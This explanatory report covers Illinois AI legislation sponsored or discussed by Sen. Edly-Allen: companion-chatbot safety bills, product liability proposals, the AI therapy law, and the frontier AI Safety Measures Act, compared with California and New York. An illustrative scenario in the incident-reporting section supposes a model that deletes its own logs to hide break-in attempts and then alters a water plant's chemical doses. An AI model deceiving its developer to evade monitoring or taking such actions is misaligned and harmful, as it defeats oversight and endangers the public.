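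The attorney general could seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $10,000 for an intentional one. Users who suffered a measurable injury because a company broke the rules on notices or crisis protocols could also sue for actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus legal fees.

A separate clause would treat injuries from any violation of the act as product defects, so it could cover the manipulative features, which the users' other right to sue leaves out. It would also apply to injuries from foreseeable harmful output that results from negligent or defective design or training.

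The same clause rules out Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services, as a defense. Illinois can't waive a federal protection, so this part would fail wherever Section 230 applies. Whether it applies to text that a company's own chatbot generates is still in dispute.

### Product liability and the April hearings

Edly-Allen also sponsored SB 3590, the AI Product Liability Act, which shares its title with SB 3502 from Sen. Rachel Ventura, a Joliet Democrat. Product liability generally lets injured people recover damages from the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. At the April 9 hearing, Ventura presented a bill that would define AI as a product and require safeguards. She said that without safeguards, companies were in effect testing powerful systems on the whole public.

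Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association objected that a product framework doesn't suit AI, which constantly evolves and responds to what people type. She said liability for the ideas that AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment" by restricting the public's right to receive information. "Undoubtedly" is too strong, because in a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let product liability claims go ahead. The speech objection is also weaker against a claim about a design feature, such as fake distress when a user tries to leave, than against a claim about an opinion the chatbot expressed.

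Edly-Allen presented SB 3261 and SB 3262 at the same hearing as SB 3312, a bill on frontier developers. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, testified that at least seven families had sued AI companies after their children used chatbots and died by suicide. He said polling showed that most Illinoisans support regulating AI, especially to protect minors.

Sen. Sue Rezin, a Republican from Morris, described "an explosion in AI companions and AI friends without guardrails." Her SB 3368 would go further than Edly-Allen's bills by requiring parental consent before a minor could use a chatbot. It would also make companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information caused physical or financial harm.

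Rezin, Ellman and nine other senators co-sponsored SB 3261, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026). SB 3262 had eight co-sponsors by late April, all Democrats, as PRIA's *Companion AI Protection Act* (2026) shows. Neither bill advanced despite this support. The Senate extended SB 3261's deadline to May 22, and LegiList's *SB 3262* shows that bill still in committee, with its latest action on the same day. The Senate sent several similar bills back to the Assignments Committee that day, including Edly-Allen's provenance bill, and almost certainly did the same with these two.

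SB 3590 went to the AI and social media subcommittee on February 18, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media*, and was still on the panel's list in the spring. SB 3901, listed as "Marriage Act-Evidence", arrived on February 25, gained a proposed amendment in March and was also still on the list in the spring. Neither its title nor its referral shows that SB 3901 is about AI, since the panel also had bills on aquifers and the noise of cryptocurrency mining. SJRCA 9, a proposed state constitutional amendment on "artificial persons", is probably not about AI, because in law the phrase usually means corporations and other organizations.

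### Ellman's bill on chatbots and self-harm

The frontier-developer part of SB 3261 closely resembles Edly-Allen's SB 315, which is now law. For chatbots, the Senate took up Ellman's legislation. Her SB 3384, introduced a day after Edly-Allen's two bills, had the same title as SB 316 and, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3384*, the same notice every three hours. SB 316 therefore seems to be based on Ellman's own bill.

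Edly-Allen had a small visible role in SB 316. She joined Ellman at the May 13 news conference on the Senate's AI package, as pictured in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ellman advances AI companion safety bill to protect youth and vulnerable users*. She also defended the whole package, telling Schweikert, "This is not one and done."

The version that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, would require operators of AI companions to:

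- detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line;
- take reasonable measures to stop the companion from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it;
- tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are talking to an automated system, and keep the companion from claiming to be human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexual material that is "harmful to minors" from users they know to be minors, and from everyone if the product is aimed at minors.

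Operators would publish a general description of their crisis protocol and the number of users they had referred to crisis services in the past year.

Like SB 3262, SB 316 would require crisis referrals and notices and let injured users sue. It adds the rules on self-harm instructions and sexual material, but leaves out the audits, the $5,000 minimum award and the limits on rewards and fake distress. If a 15-year-old tried to end a conversation and her companion chatbot begged her to stay because it would be lonely, SB 3262 would forbid the plea, but SB 316 would allow it as long as the chatbot didn't claim to be human. If the girl then said she wanted to die, both bills would require a referral to a crisis service, but only SB 3262 would require the chatbot to end the conversation.

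SB 316 also covers fewer products. An early version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316*, based coverage on whether a system was "capable of meeting a user's social needs", a test of ability like Edly-Allen's. The final text requires that a product be designed to simulate a sustained relationship in all three of these ways: remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that never asks about feelings unprompted might fall outside the bill, even though some of the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides concern ChatGPT.

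SB 316 exempts bots designed and marketed mainly for business use, along with some game characters, voice assistants, classroom tools and car navigation systems. The trade association NetChoice (2026) told the House Executive Committee on May 27 that the bill's definition was so broad that it would cover workplace software. That objection doesn't fit the text well, given the business exemption and because few workplace tools ask unprompted emotional questions. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies were trying to shape states' chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. SB 316's exemption for voice assistants is fairly narrow, since it doesn't cover devices that sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke emotional responses.

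NetChoice also argued that the rule on minors would push companies to collect more personal data. Under SB 316, a company can count as knowing a user's age from its own inferences, including those it makes for advertising. But the bill says it doesn't require companies to collect anything new, so a company could reduce its legal exposure by inferring less. The greater danger may be that companies avoid finding out which users are children.

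NetChoice objected to a clause preserving product liability suits, saying that nobody can foresee everything an AI system might produce. But the clause leaves existing law in place and creates no new claim. Edly-Allen's version would have gone further by defining certain injuries as product defects.

NetChoice had a better point about enforcement. The attorney general and the state's attorney of any county could bring cases, and they might read terms such as "reasonable measures" differently. But Illinois already enforces its general consumer fraud law this way, so companies that sell to the public there face the same risk now.

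Republican Sen. Erica Harriss of Glen Carbon supported the self-harm bill, according to WAND's *Bipartisan AI safety, privacy bills await action in Illinois House*. The bill was still waiting for a House vote in the final days of the spring session, which ended on May 31, and no later House vote or signature is confirmed. As of November 25, lawmakers had three working days left in the year (Crawford, Wheeler and Gorner, 2026, *State Week*). SB 316 will die in January 2027 unless the House passes it first.

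### The 2025 law on AI therapy

Illinois already limits AI in mental health care through Rep. Bob Morgan's HB 1806, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (Public Act 104-0054), which took effect on August 1, 2025. The act bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for some supporting tasks such as preparing notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

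The act already exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. SB 316 would also exempt chatbots that comply with its rules and don't provide therapy. This exemption would reassure companies more than it would change the law, because people could still dispute whether a chatbot that comforts a depressed user is providing therapy.

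## What does her frontier AI law require, and why does she want states to act?

Edly-Allen's law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), regulates the companies that train the most powerful AI models. From January 2027, those companies must report serious safety incidents to the state. From January 2028, the largest of them must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. The Act doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Edly-Allen says she is unwilling to wait for Congress, and in June 2026 she signed a letter opposing a federal proposal to suspend some state AI laws for three years.

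### From SB 3312 to SB 315

Edly-Allen filed her first bill with this title, SB 3312, on February 3, 2026, the same day as her chatbot bills. It would have made large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents, and created a consortium to build ILCompute, a public cloud computing service. Its official summary doesn't mention audits. The bill gained ten co-sponsors and several deadline extensions, but the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). It no longer mattered by then, because the Senate had passed SB 315 the day before.

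Senate President Don Harmon filed SB 315 as a shell bill in January 2025, and its title in the records is still "BUSINESS-TECH". Edly-Allen filed an amendment with the new text on May 11, 2026, and became chief sponsor the next day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

That amendment followed months of closed-door negotiations. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, hired lobbyists in Springfield. Edly-Allen had also been sponsoring a Senate version of HB 4705, a stricter bill from Rep. Daniel Didech, a Buffalo Grove Democrat, that included child-safety rules for chatbots. She said she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. Moore doesn't report whose red lines they were. Anthropic supported Didech's bill, so it probably wasn't the company that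 objected to the chatbot rules.

Senate Minority Leader John Curran complained in committee on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Over the next eight days, Edly-Allen filed three more amendments, which set qualifications for auditors, protected companies' confidential information, delayed the main duties until 2028 and added registration and fees. The state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI had asked for the changes, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). Curran later signed on as a co-sponsor.

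The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and only Republicans voted against it. Didech led it in the House, which passed it 110–0 on May 27. The House didn't change the text, so the Senate didn't have to vote again. Pritzker signed it on July 6, and it became Public Act 104-0538.

### What companies must do, and when

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same computing threshold as SB 3261, 10^26 operations. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

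The Act also covers the same catastrophic risks as SB 3261, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

The enacted text sets the damage threshold at $1 billion. Two news reports, Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) and WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026), incorrectly give it as $1 million. The difference matters because a single ransomware attack on a mid-sized company can easily cost more than $1 million.

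Sources also disagree about when the law starts. Dougherty gives January 1, 2028, while the Illinois Senate Democrats announced "Jan. 1", meaning 2027. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The duties that start in 2027 are:

- All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.
- All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, covering its intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output.
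- Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Large developers must register every year, name their main owners and pay a share of the cost of running the law.

In their transparency reports, large developers must also summarize the risk assessments they made under their frameworks. A company without a framework could argue in 2027 that it has nothing to summarize. This gap should matter little, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

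The framework must cover ten subjects. A company must explain how it decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also address the security of unreleased model weights and the possibility that a model will get around human oversight. The company must publish changes to the framework within 30 days, as in SB 3261. It may redact trade secrets and security details.

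The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers the framework and the other duties in the same section of the Act, but not incident reporting or whistleblower protection.

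Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees the anonymous channel and monthly updates that SB 3261 proposed. A new clause in the state's Whistleblower Act protects other employees too, covering anyone who discloses a violation in good faith.

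The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading companies it is a much smaller share. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no penalty under that clause.

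Edly-Allen's frontier AI law doesn't change people's existing rights to sue. By contrast, Sen. Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

### One incident and two deadlines

Suppose that on a Monday morning in March 2027, engineers at a large developer notice gaps in the logs of a model they use internally. By 3 p.m. on Tuesday they have worked out that the model deleted the entries to hide attempts to break into outside computer systems. Nobody was testing it for that behavior. This is probably a critical safety incident, a term that covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

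The company has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. That was probably Tuesday afternoon rather than Monday morning, so the report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday. The company must send it to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and the company can amend it later.

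At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the engineers discover that the model has got into a water plant's control system and changed the chemical doses, which could kill people. The company has until 10 a.m. on Thursday to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The other report to the state is still due on Friday.

The company wouldn't have to report the deception if the engineers had set up a test to provoke it. It also wouldn't have to report the theft of the model's weights unless the theft led to death or injury or qualified in some other way. That is a serious omission, since the state might want to know about stolen weights before anyone gets hurt.

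The public won't see the reports, which are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The emergency management agency will publish anonymized information about them in an annual report to the governor and legislature, starting by January 1, 2029.

### What an audit can show

Edly-Allen said of the audits in May, "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within," as Moore reported. Anthropic and OpenAI both testified for the bill. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic later said his company was the first AI lab to support the bill and called independent verification "an important step", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Both companies would still prefer a single federal law.

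TechNet, the industry group that had criticized her chatbot bills, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications. She had a point, because the Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and the field has no settled standards for auditing the safety of frontier models. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

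Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive requirement for startups. That objection is weak because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to hire an auditor. He also objected to the definition of a frontier model, and that complaint is stronger. The Act counts the computing used in the original training run, so a startup that modifies a very large open model might qualify as a frontier developer. But it would have to meet only the lighter requirements, such as transparency and incident reports.

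Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, who helped shape the bill, raised a more basic problem with the audits. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A company that promises to do four things and does all four passes, even if its model is still too risky to release. Wisor told Dougherty that the law was "a huge step forward" but that outside experts should next evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready.

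Wisor's criticism also weakens TechNet's. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with a written plan makes fewer subjective judgments than one who must decide whether a model is safe. But the more closely an audit keeps to the plan, the less it reveals about how dangerous the model is. The audit should still make it harder for a company to publish an impressive plan and ignore it.

### A national standard set by three states

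California and New York passed similar laws in late 2025. The table draws on analyses by the law firms Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
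| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Registration | Every year | None | Every two years |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Bar on local rules | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |

The annual audit is the main thing Illinois adds. Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but both law firms say New York requires none. The confusion may arise because New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

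Supporters of the three laws hope companies will follow them across the country, making them a de facto national standard without an act of Congress. A developer that offers the same model everywhere can't easily follow a safety plan in only some states. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators in April that aligned state laws could set "a de facto national direction of travel". Edly-Allen said more generally that Illinois could "lead the nation by setting clear expectations".

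TechNet's Jarrett Catlin objected at the April hearings that states will instead write conflicting rules, and he warned against making Illinois "a compliance outlier". Kudon later argued that the audit requirement had already broken a plan for all three states to use the same framework in the first year.

This objection is fairly weak against SB 315 because the three laws share their main definitions, and Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the other two to need only modest adjustments before 2028. The objection would be stronger if several more states required audits under different standards. It is also stronger for chatbots, education and therapy, where states have less of a common model to copy.

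### Her case for state action

Edly-Allen mainly compares AI to social media, which she thinks governments left without guardrails for too long. At the April hearings, she said "we cannot afford to get AI wrong" (Schweikert, 2026, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*). She asked whether legislators would act on lessons they had already learned.

She also points to how quickly AI has spread. In May, she said ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Netflix took ten years and Facebook four and a half. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, she compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and said the bill would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs."

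The social media comparison suits her chatbot and deepfake bills better than SB 315, which is about single disasters rather than harms that build up over years among millions of users, as social media's did. The argument about a preventable catastrophe fits the law much better, because a fine after an attack with a biological weapon would not help the victims. Wisor testified that three leading AI companies' own evaluations showed their models could meaningfully help someone build such a weapon, which is some evidence that the risk is real.

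"We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," Edly-Allen said at the signing. She also joked that an AI taught to fish "might just empty the whole river" while working out how. The joke and the Act's clause on models that evade control both concern systems that pursue a task in ways nobody wanted.

Edly-Allen has repeatedly denied that she wants to stop innovation. She told the committee on May 13 that the bill was about balancing AI's "great promise" with its potential harms, Capitol News Illinois reported, and she said much the same at the signing. The law is consistent with her position on innovation, since it blocks no release and exempts smaller companies from the most expensive requirements. It does less to address the harms. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called many of its requirements modest for technology of this scale, and worried that they might become the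 long-term norm instead of a first step.

### Her position on federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could undo much of this. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force on state AI laws, according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders 'won't back down' following Trump's order limiting AI regulation*. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the administration can challenge one in court. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

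Edly-Allen filed SB 3312 about two months after the order. She stated her position on preemption most clearly in a letter to Congress dated June 16, 2026, when SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature. The letter opposed a provision in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), that would preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years. The signers were 203 legislators from 42 states, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

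Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that organized the letter, lists Edly-Allen among the signers. The signers objected that the draft would override state protections without replacing them with federal ones, and predicted that technology companies would use its broad wording in court against laws it was never meant to cover. They also made her argument about social media, that letting Silicon Valley write its own rules had left the industry unaccountable. The letter's examples were mostly about copyright, discrimination and privacy, but SB 315 would have been an obvious target because it regulates the companies that develop models.

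The signers did not oppose federal regulation as such, and said they were ready to work on national policy. SB 315 likewise lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, as long as that standard also requires independent audits. The accord that Trump reached with six technology companies in September 2026 calls for outside audits but isn't binding, so it almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

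The letter and the Act are in some tension, because SB 315 stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models, much as the draft federal bill would have stopped the states. The difference is that Illinois also set its own rules.

Didech told Capitol News Illinois in November that a robust federal law would be better than 50 different state laws. That month Pritzker called on Congress to regulate AI without overriding what states had done, WTTW News reported. In September he had created a state AI Cabinet to explore further regulation (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*). As of early December 2026, there is no known amendment to SB 315, agency rule under it or lawsuit against it.
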